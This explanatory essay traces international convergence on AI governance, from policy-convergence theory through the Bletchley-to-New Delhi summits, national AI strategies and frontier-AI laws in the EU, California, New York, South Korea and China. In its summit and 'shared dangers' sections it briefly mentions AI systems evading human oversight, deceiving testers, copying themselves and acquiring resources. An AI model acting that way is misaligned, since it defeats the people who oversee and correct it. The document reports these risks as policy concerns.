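# International agreement on AI risk and safety, and how governments and AI companies work together on it

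## What does it mean for AI governance to converge, and how did the talks begin?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, but since 2023 governments have also met to discuss frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies offer these models in many countries at once, and a harm that begins in one country, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, can easily reach others. Governments held four summits on the subject between November 2023 and February 2026, and each ended in a declaration that is not legally binding.

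Four kinds of actor take part in these talks. Governments pass laws and sign the declarations. International bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies) give governments a place to negotiate and publish their own principles. The European Union is also an international body, but it appears on signature lists beside countries because it can make law that binds its members. AI companies build the models and know most about them. AI safety institutes, whose official names sometimes change, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

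It is hard to tell from the number of signatures alone whether all this activity is producing common rules. Political scientists have studied the same problem in other fields for decades, and their terms help describe it here.

### Degree, direction and scope

Policy convergence is the tendency of policies in different jurisdictions to become more alike over time. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines it more fully as any increase, over a given period and across a given set of jurisdictions, in the similarity of one or more features of a policy, such as its objectives, instruments or settings (how high a tax is, for instance). By this definition, countries that have always had similar rules have not converged. Convergence refers to a result, whatever produced it, while scholars use other words for the processes. They call it "transfer" when one government uses what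 it knows of another's policy, and "diffusion" when a policy spreads through a whole population of governments. Neither has to end in convergence, since a government can study its neighbour's law and then rewrite it or decide against it.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, measure convergence in three ways. Degree is how much the differences between countries' policies have shrunk. Direction is whether the average rule has become stricter or laxer. Scope is how many countries and policies the change covers.

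These do not always coincide, as an invented example shows. Suppose somebody scores the AI rules of five countries for strictness, from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), on two dates.

| Country | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.83 | 0.63 |

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. At the first date the squared distances are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 8, so the standard deviation is about 2.83. At the second date they are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which gives about 0.63. Judged by the degree of convergence, this is a great success, but the average rule is a third weaker and country E has dropped more than half of its regime. Country A's government could truthfully tell its voters that it had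 tightened its rules while joining an international trend.

If we include five more countries that score 10 at both dates, the standard deviation across all ten rises from 2.83 at the first date to 3.03 at the second. The original five have moved closer to one another but further from the other five. Holzinger and Knill warn that convergence inside a group need not mean convergence overall. Any claim that "the world" is converging on AI therefore depends on which countries are included.

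Spread is the most common measure of convergence, but Knill lists three others: whether laggards catch up with leaders, whether the countries' ranking changes, and whether countries move closer to some model policy. In the example, a campaigner whose model policy scores 10 would see the same data as a retreat, because the five countries' average distance from that policy grows from 4 to 6.

Real AI rules do not come with scores, which matters most when judging whether they are converging towards stricter or laxer regulation. Holzinger and Knill point out that this judgement is possible only where a policy comes in degrees and people agree which end of the scale is stricter. Policy instruments seldom meet both conditions. For example, whether a ban on a few uses of AI is stricter than compulsory testing of every large model depends on which harm one fears. Holzinger and Knill also count only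 the policies that governments adopt, not their effects, because they consider adoption a poor guide to what happens afterwards. A finding of convergence in this sense therefore means that governments have similar policies on paper.

### Why policies become alike

Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, warned against assuming that similar rules in two countries must result from cross-border influence. The governments may simply have faced the same problem. Holzinger and Knill call this independent problem-solving and compare it to people opening umbrellas in a rainstorm without copying each other. They expect it to produce little convergence, because governments under the same pressure will respond in different ways, just as some people in the rain put on a hat or run for shelter instead.

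Other similarities come from communication. A government may study what worked elsewhere and borrow it. Experts from several countries may work out a common solution and take it home. An international body may promote a model and embarrass those who ignore it. Or a government may copy what most others have done because it doesn't want to be the odd one out. Bennett thought this last kind of imitation becomes more likely the more urgent a problem seems, since there is less time for analysis. Bennett also expected it with innovations whose consequences nobody yet understands, and AI fits both descriptions.

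Harmonisation is different because countries negotiate a common rule and are then legally required to follow it. A minimum standard tends to raise average strictness, because lax countries must meet it and strict ones can keep their tougher rules. A uniform standard usually falls near the middle, but somewhat closer to what the more powerful states wanted. How similar countries become depends on how precise the rule is and whether anyone can enforce it. Holzinger and Knill regard the EU, with its courts and fines, as unusually strong on enforcement.

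Governments' rules can also converge through competition, when firms threaten to take their business elsewhere and governments loosen their rules to keep them. The theory predicts that this mainly weakens rules about how a firm makes things, which raise its costs at home. Rules about the product itself can become weaker or stricter, because if a strict country can lawfully keep non-compliant goods out of its market, foreign producers have a reason to meet its standard. If this carries over to AI, rules about how developers train their models are more exposed to a race to the bottom than rules about the tests that any model sold in the country must pass.

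The last cause is coercion, which Holzinger and Knill call imposition. A stronger outside power makes a government adopt a policy, typically in exchange for money, as when the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. The adopted policy is nearly identical to the one demanded, but a single state seldom imposes a policy on many countries.

Gilardi and Wasserfallen's *Policy Diffusion* uses a shorter list, grouping most of the processes by which policies spread under learning, emulation and competition. The longer list is more useful for AI because it separates harmonisation from promotion. Holzinger and Knill place non-binding international agreements under promotion, as a form of communication, and every AI summit declaration so far has been non-binding. Such a declaration can put pressure on a government to explain itself, but it creates no binding obligation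 that the government could breach. The theory also predicts that communication works best between countries that already share institutions and cultural ties, so it gives little reason to expect communication alone to bring, for example, American and Chinese rules closer together.

### Risks, instruments and legal force

Governments can agree about AI at three levels, and agreement at one does not bring the others with it.

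A newspaper could report "agreement on AI safety" when governments agree on a risk but differ on the instrument they use to address it, or on that instrument's legal force. For example, three governments might all accept that a frontier model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The first requires pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release, and can fine a company that skips the test. The second chooses a different instrument and asks each developer to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The third also chooses pre-deployment testing, but with less legal force, because it relies on companies' promises.

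Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, use the term "divergence within convergence" to describe jurisdictions that adopt the same broad goals but carry them out differently. They take the idea from Howlett and Rayner, who found that countries could share the language of sustainability and still choose quite different policy instruments to pursue it.

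The political scientist Peter Hall argued that ideas are the hardest part of a policy to change, because they are rooted in people's deeper beliefs, and that instruments and settings change more easily. Knill reports this view and notes that others dispute it. With AI, shared language about danger came early and shared instruments have lagged. This seems to contradict Hall, but the evidence is weak, because a government can easily sign a statement about catastrophic harm without any of its officials having changed their minds.

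### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, which the UK convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, had a narrow purpose. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as finding the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

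The Bletchley agreement was about safety. The signatories worried about people deliberately misusing frontier models and about models behaving in ways their makers did not intend. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were much vaguer about policy instruments. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and they promised to build "respective" policies while recognising that their approaches "may differ". The agreement created no legal duties.

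The broader group agreed that there was a danger, and on the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing as a way to address it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, together with the leaders of ten AI companies and divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral AI. Most of the governments were Western, and China did not take part.

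The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the summit's three texts together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration named safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and an annex supported AI safety institutes and a network to connect them. The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not join this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. AI companies also made their own safety pledges at the summit.

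The Seoul ministers' statement is the most exact of all the summit texts about severe risk, which suggests that safety had not begun to decline even though it now shared the agenda with other topics. Ministers wrote that a model could pose such a risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. A model could also do so if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers took a step from naming risks towards choosing tools to manage them by planning to work out thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

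France, with India as co-host, held the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and deliberately renamed it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS contrasts Bletchley, which was capped at 100 people, with Paris, where more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and investment. By its count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS lists the declaration's actions as a public-interest AI platform, work on AI's environmental effects and a network of observatories to study jobs. The list does not include the thresholds from Seoul. The signatories still committed themselves to AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, but the declaration no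 longer described what might be unsafe.

China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesman told reporters that the UK agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the "harder questions around national security". According to CSIS, the American delegation disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

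It is debatable how much weight to give Britain's reason for refusing to sign the declaration. The defence think tank RUSI suggested in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy, but days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's move away from the earlier focus on AI safety, but were still dissatisfied with the summit's outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity, and some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

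India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States, China and the UK all endorsed the resulting declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when the text came out, a day later than expected. The list grew afterwards. The copy that the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The embassy's list includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

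A text that all of these signatories can accept is unlikely to commit any of them to much. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. The closest it comes is a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times and describes nearly every initiative in the document. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), reported criticism that the statement was too generic to protect the public.

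The American signature is easy to explain. The New Delhi declaration focuses on growth, access and voluntary measures and acknowledges national sovereignty, which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. The British signature is harder to explain, because the text offers no more on global governance or national security than the Paris declaration, which the UK had found inadequate on both a year earlier. The government's standards may have changed, or it may simply not have wanted to be left off a list of signatories that now included the United States.

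The summits have succeeded in scope, growing from 28 countries to 87 in a little over two years. CSIS says the larger crowd in Paris made consensus harder, but group size can't fully explain why some declarations have less content than others. Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' meeting had groups of almost equal size, yet the Seoul text is much more precise. It also mattered who hosted and who held office in Washington. The declarations can't show the degree of convergence, because all signatories sign identical words, however far apart their laws are. As for direction, Holzinger and Knill expect international promotion to pull standards upwards because they assume that international bodies promote the strictest national approach available. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi promoted AI adoption instead.

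Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 and said that his country wanted to press for the participation of developing countries and for governance that works in practice. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, which differ considerably from the Seoul statement's concerns about engineered weapons and models escaping human control. He was speaking at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries and gave governments a second forum to discuss the same questions.

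## Do national policy documents show governments converging?

In a national AI strategy, a government tells a mainly domestic audience what it wants from AI, how it plans to get there and which values it means to respect. Companies have no legal duty to follow the strategy, but it is a better guide to the government's own priorities than a summit declaration that dozens of delegations negotiated.

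Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed in the same year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one. Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies from 205 states, including some outside the UN, and by the end of 2025 they had found 95, with another 30 in preparation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number is still growing, especially among lower-income economies. Nearly half the world's states now have a national AI strategy, and none had one ten years ago. This is convergence of a kind, though the contents of the strategies may still differ.

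### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin compared 74 national strategies with one another, and then with three regional ones. They divided the contents into goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it will do so) and principles (the values it will uphold). They read the documents once to list recurring themes, then again to give each strategy a 1 for every theme it contained and a 0 for every theme it lacked, copying out the text that justified each 1. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, got a 1 for supporting research partly because it described new university degrees in AI.

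The table gives their main counts. The last column adds the standard deviation, the measure of spread from the previous section.

| Theme | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Share | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% | 0.20 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 92% | 0.27 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% | 0.38 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% | 0.40 |
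| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% | 0.46 |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% | 0.40 |

Governments overwhelmingly want to fund research, become competitive and behave ethically. They agree much less on what restrictions they would impose. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Discussions of ethics regularly mention privacy, transparency and trust, but fewer than 35 strategies mention human dignity, and fewer than 35 mention diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin worry that this amounts to "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments.

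If a theme is scored 1 when a strategy contains it and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the share of strategies that contain it, *p*. The ones are 1 − *p* away from the average and the zeros are *p* away, so the average squared distance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The spread is the square root of this. For research support, 0.96 × 0.04 is about 0.04, which gives a spread of about 0.20. For human rights, 0.31 × 0.69 is about 0.21, which gives 0.46. The largest possible spread is 0.5, which occurs when exactly half the strategies contain the theme.

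Faveri and Bhasin don't calculate a spread. In effect, they treat a common theme as a sign of convergence and an uncommon one as a sign of divergence. Two rows of the table show the difficulty with this. Of the 74 strategies, 59 aim at AI leadership and 15 aim at national security. The two themes have exactly the same spread, because 59 strategies include the first and 59 leave out the second. Yet Faveri and Bhasin count AI leadership as convergence and national security as divergence. A theme in only two strategies would have a spread of 0.16, lower than that of research support, and a theme no government had thought of would have a spread of zero, or perfect agreement.

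Shared omissions are very weak evidence of agreement, because governments leave topics out for different reasons. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security may be rare because countries deal with it in separate defence documents, as Canada does. Other governments may have considered the subject and rejected it, or never considered it. A low spread is therefore useful evidence of convergence only when the share is also high.

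The human rights figure counts only strategies that present human rights as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin have a separate category for strategies that uphold rights as a principle, but they give no total for it, so some of the other 51 strategies may still uphold human rights.

### Similar from the start

The inclusion of research support in 71 of the 74 strategies limits how much they can have converged on this theme, though it can't show whether they became more alike over time. Thirty-five of the strategies date from 2020 or earlier and 39 from later years. Only three of the 74 lack research support, so at least 32 of the early 35 must have included it. Even if all three exceptions were early ones, the share would have risen only from 91% to 100%. By the same reasoning, at least 29 of the early 35, or 83%, included ethical use. On these two themes, which had the strongest agreement in the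 study, most of the early strategies were already alike, and most of the later ones were too.

Faveri and Bhasin think that convergence sped up after 2020, and they report that explainability and reliability became notably more common as principles. But their charts show how many strategies contained a theme each year, not what share did. The number of strategies published was three in 2017, 18 in 2019 and five in 2022, so almost any theme will appear to surge in 2019. They recognise the problem but decided against percentages because some years have so few documents. They could have avoided this by grouping the years into an early and a late period.

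It is also unclear exactly which countries the 74 strategies represent. Faveri and Bhasin counted an updated strategy as an additional one, so there are not necessarily 74 countries in the sample. They excluded strategies that were not in English and reported 11 of these, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in another language. Those 20 include six of the nine Latin American countries that the appendix lists as having accessible strategies. Governments that publish in English probably do so partly to attract foreign partners and investors, which might make the sample sound more uniform and more ambitious than the full set.

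### Countries and their regions

The other half of the study compares countries' strategies with those of their regions. Like the European Commission, EU members support regulation and want to lead in AI and build skills and capacity. Many members do not share the Commission's emphasis on diversity and inclusion, but members mention human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission does.

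African countries are closest to their regional strategy on goals, approaches and principles alike. Only two of their national goals are missing from the African Union's text. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that many African governments use the regional strategy as a blueprint because they have limited capacity to develop AI policy on their own. The Nordic-Baltic countries share ethical commitments with their region but relatively few practical plans. Five goals and ten approaches appear in both the national and regional documents. Faveri and Bhasin see the Nordic-Baltic strategy as more a declaration of values than a plan.

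If the African explanation is right, a non-binding text has done more to align national strategies than the EU's formal processes. The dates make this less certain, because the African Union published its strategy in 2024 and the EU document in the study dates from 2025, so older national strategies cannot have borrowed from either. Ireland's 2024 strategy, for instance, resembles the Commission's plan for leadership but came first. Members may have followed earlier regional drafts and plans, or regional officials may have based their documents on what members were already doing.

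### American and Chinese documents

A closer reading of fewer texts can show whether two governments mean the same thing by "ethical", which a yes-or-no score of broad strategy documents can't. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, examined 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public. They sorted 430 relevant passages by risk and by method of governance, then graded the overlap between the two countries. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some shared understanding but with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

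| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
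| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Only one of the eight risks received the lowest grade, compared with five of the twelve ways of governing. The details suggest that countries can agree more easily on how to define a risk than on how to govern it. The American standards agency NIST defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and Chinese official documents use the word in much the same way. To agree on a way of governing, countries also have to settle who must do what and when the duty begins, which leaves many more points on which to differ.

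For example, the United States and China have both required companies to report AI systems to the state, but for different reasons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. China requires companies to register services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The reasons for using outside auditors also differ. American documents treat them as desirable in themselves, while Chinese documents treat them as an option for companies that lack the staff to test their own systems.

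The gap between risks and instruments is therefore partly real and partly a product of the method, since a broad label will always match more easily than a detailed procedure. Siddiqui and colleagues also had to decide for themselves how much difference separates "moderate" from "weak". Two of them graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which is sensible, but they published no figure for how often they had disagreed. Another team might well have drawn the lines elsewhere. (Faveri and Bhasin give no such figure for their coding either.)

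A bigger problem is that the two sets of documents differ in who wrote them. Thirteen of the Chinese texts come from companies, but only three of the American ones do. The strong overlap on using AI for safety, for example, rests on comparing instructions in Biden's order with papers by the Chinese companies Tencent and Zhipu and the practice of a state-linked research academy. This is better evidence of what Chinese engineers think than of what the Chinese government has decided. The evidence on bringing stakeholders together comes partly from draft laws by Chinese legal scholars, which the state has not adopted.

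The study by Siddiqui and colleagues is best read as a record of where the two countries stood in early 2024, because they collected their documents that April. Executive-branch texts supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, with Biden's order prominent among them, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that some American policies have outlasted changes of president, such as work on technical standards and limits on chip exports to China. That is a fair point, but it doesn't resolve the problem for the grades on registration, evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), because much of the American evidence for them came from the order itself.

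### Comparisons that find more difference

Other researchers have studied similar documents and found the differences more striking. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on how much weight it gave to eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The countries fell into four clusters that do not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States shares a cluster with Britain, Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden. China is with India, Japan and Estonia, while Germany and France are with Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

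This is compatible with Faveri and Bhasin's results. Nearly every government mentions ethics and growth and so gets a 1 for both, but some write a paragraph about ethics and others a chapter. Strategies therefore look more alike when researchers count mentions than when they weigh emphasis.

Antoine and Chalmers argue that reading national strategies is a more reliable guide to where regulation is heading than assuming three blocs. But their results give reason to doubt that strategies are much of a guide to regulation. Germany and Italy fall into different clusters, yet the EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, applies to both. A country's position also depends heavily on which document is used, and a shorter one can apparently move it a long way. Antoine and Chalmers used the US government's 2025 Action Plan but note that its legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country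 somewhere else on their map.

Governments agree most on economic policy, but even there they share goals and differ in methods. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) found that strategies from 25 countries of varying income share a commitment to innovation and put sustained emphasis on research capacity and computing infrastructure, usually with private partners. The strategies differ over how to get businesses to use AI. Some plan extensive subsidies, tax credits or procurement rules, while others barely mention them. A minority of governments want to lead in setting technical standards, but most are content to use existing international ones.

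The bluntest disagreement comes from *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that there is no international consensus on handling the problems AI causes and that there are no common policies. The paper examines official documents from 11 countries and the EU, and reports how often ten words appear in the documents of ten of those countries. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in Australia's documents, about 19 times its share in China's (0.046%). South Africa's documents use "ethic" heavily, while Canada's don't use it at all.

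Word counts can't support such a sweeping conclusion. The Chinese government can regulate a danger strictly while rarely using the word "risk", and the documents include laws, guidelines and plans, which differ in style. The results also depend on which words are counted. Koundouri and colleagues report that "risks", "safety" and "ethics" are the most important words in the documents. But none of the ten words they counted concerns growth or investment, so the published counts can't show whether governments care more about safety or about money.

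Governments' actions make a stronger case for divergence. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) reports that the major powers went in different directions during the year. The Trump administration rolled back most of the Biden-era safety rules while American states passed a patchwork of laws. The EU continued to build the framework for its AI Act under pressure to simplify it, and China tried to balance control with growth while pushing AI into more sectors. These differences don't contradict the finding that national strategies resemble each other, since governments may have agreed most easily when their commitments weren't binding. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a way to classify AI regulation, treats national strategies as soft law and warns that the binding rules now replacing soft law could fragment international cooperation where they diverge.

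### Growth and ethics, but not severe risk

None of the three comparisons of national strategies measures concern about catastrophic harm separately. Faveri and Bhasin's list of themes includes "safe and responsible AI" and "ensure safety and security", but nothing specific to engineered weapons, frontier models or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Antoine and Chalmers's eight themes and Radu's eight dimensions have no such category either. Faveri and Bhasin drew their themes from the documents, so the absence suggests that such language was uncommon, though they may have found some and counted it under safety in general.

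Koundouri and colleagues report that none of the national documents they examined mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities). This is weak evidence that governments are neglecting the subject, because a law can cover very capable systems under another name. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules for "general-purpose AI models".

Siddiqui and colleagues come closest to a direct test with their category of dangerous capabilities, where they found moderate overlap. The overlap was greatest for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), although Chinese documents mentioned them less often. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed the reference from a later draft. The Chinese research academy's safety test covered hazardous chemicals, but as a type of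 illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead addressed how much AI would help somebody build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more American discussion of them.

The largest collection of texts shows a similar order of priorities, at least for the United States. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, most of them American. The risks that appear in the most documents include security weaknesses, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks that appear in the fewest include environmental harm, the concentration of power and interactions between several AI systems. An earlier version of the map showed a lack of emphasis on frontier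 systems. Language models classified the documents, and the Initiative warns that they tend to overrate documents that merely sound like governance. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team checked five models against six human reviewers on just six documents before scaling up.

A document can also mention a risk but say or do little about it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which applies the same kind of classification to 684 American federal documents, concludes that most documents that mention a risk give only limited detail about it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk, giving 1 point for a reference to the risk, 2 for some measures against it and 3 for measures with enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a mere reference. This is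 one person's scoring in a forum post, and averaging over 29 risks penalises any law meant to address only a few. Even so, it illustrates how much a yes-or-no count can overstate what a document does about risks.

National strategies converge much more clearly on growth and ethics than on severe risk, partly because of their age. Fifty-one of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied date from 2022 or earlier, before governments first met at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. They observe that second-generation plans give more weight to safety frameworks, computing power and control over data, and suggest adding these themes to the list for future studies.

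## Which dangers and safeguards do different countries' rules share?

National AI strategies contain little about severe risk, but since 2024 several governments have passed laws or published technical frameworks that deal with it directly. The strongest case that these newer rules are converging is *The Essential Convergence*, a 90-page report that the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, launched in Geneva in July 2026. The launch notice, ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, describes the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as adopting "complementary approaches" to the worst AI risks.

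The think tank identifies four shared dangers. First, AI could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help, and its use in nuclear early-warning systems could leave commanders too little time to catch a mistake. Second, it could help people without expert training make biological or chemical weapons. Third, it could spread persuasive falsehoods on a large scale. Fourth, highly autonomous systems could escape human control, for example by copying themselves, acquiring resources or deceiving their testers.

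*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives the fullest account of the shared safeguards. According to the article, governments are settling on a compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), and models trained with more computation than this would face extra duties. Governments also want developers to test frontier models before release and to report serious incidents promptly, for which the article suggests a deadline of about 72 hours. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes building a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks" on this common ground. Countries would keep their own laws and share only definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of responding to a crisis.

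But much of the evidence for this is not law. Of GCSP's examples of pre-release testing, only the EU's AI Act puts a general legal duty on developers. The others are an American executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme, frameworks from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Emirati company G42, and some Chinese technical standards. GCSP also writes that Brazil and South Korea "have passed laws", but in its own summary it describes both countries as still developing theirs. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Brazil's was still a draft that February, when speakers presented it at a conference described in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026).

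### Four laws and a framework

Five texts are specific enough to test the claims against.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, try to make it fail, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish providers that ignored these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

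California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. The law is milder than SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the vetoed bill would have imposed strict liability on developers and given them 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 gives them 15 days and has no "rigid testing regime".

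New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and the final version does not require outside audits. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator gained broad power to write further rules, so the two states' laws may diverge again.

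South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), officials called the act's safety duties for frontier models a world first. The EU's duties had already applied for five months, so the claim holds only if it is limited to individual countries.

China's text is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

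| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act | China Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | No known figure |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above the threshold, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above the threshold; the heaviest duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California | Developers, if the model is also state of the art and could seriously affect life, safety or rights | Anyone who builds or uses AI, as guidance |
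| Testing duty | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No set tests; developers publish and follow their own framework | As in California | Risk management programme that draws on adversarial testing | Recommended |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 24 hours, with follow-up reports | None that binds |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
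| Status, December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with no fines for the first year | Non-binding |

Laws with similar headings can carry very different penalties. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. A fine as small as South Korea's will not worry a frontier developer, but the Korean ministry can already inspect companies and issue corrective orders.

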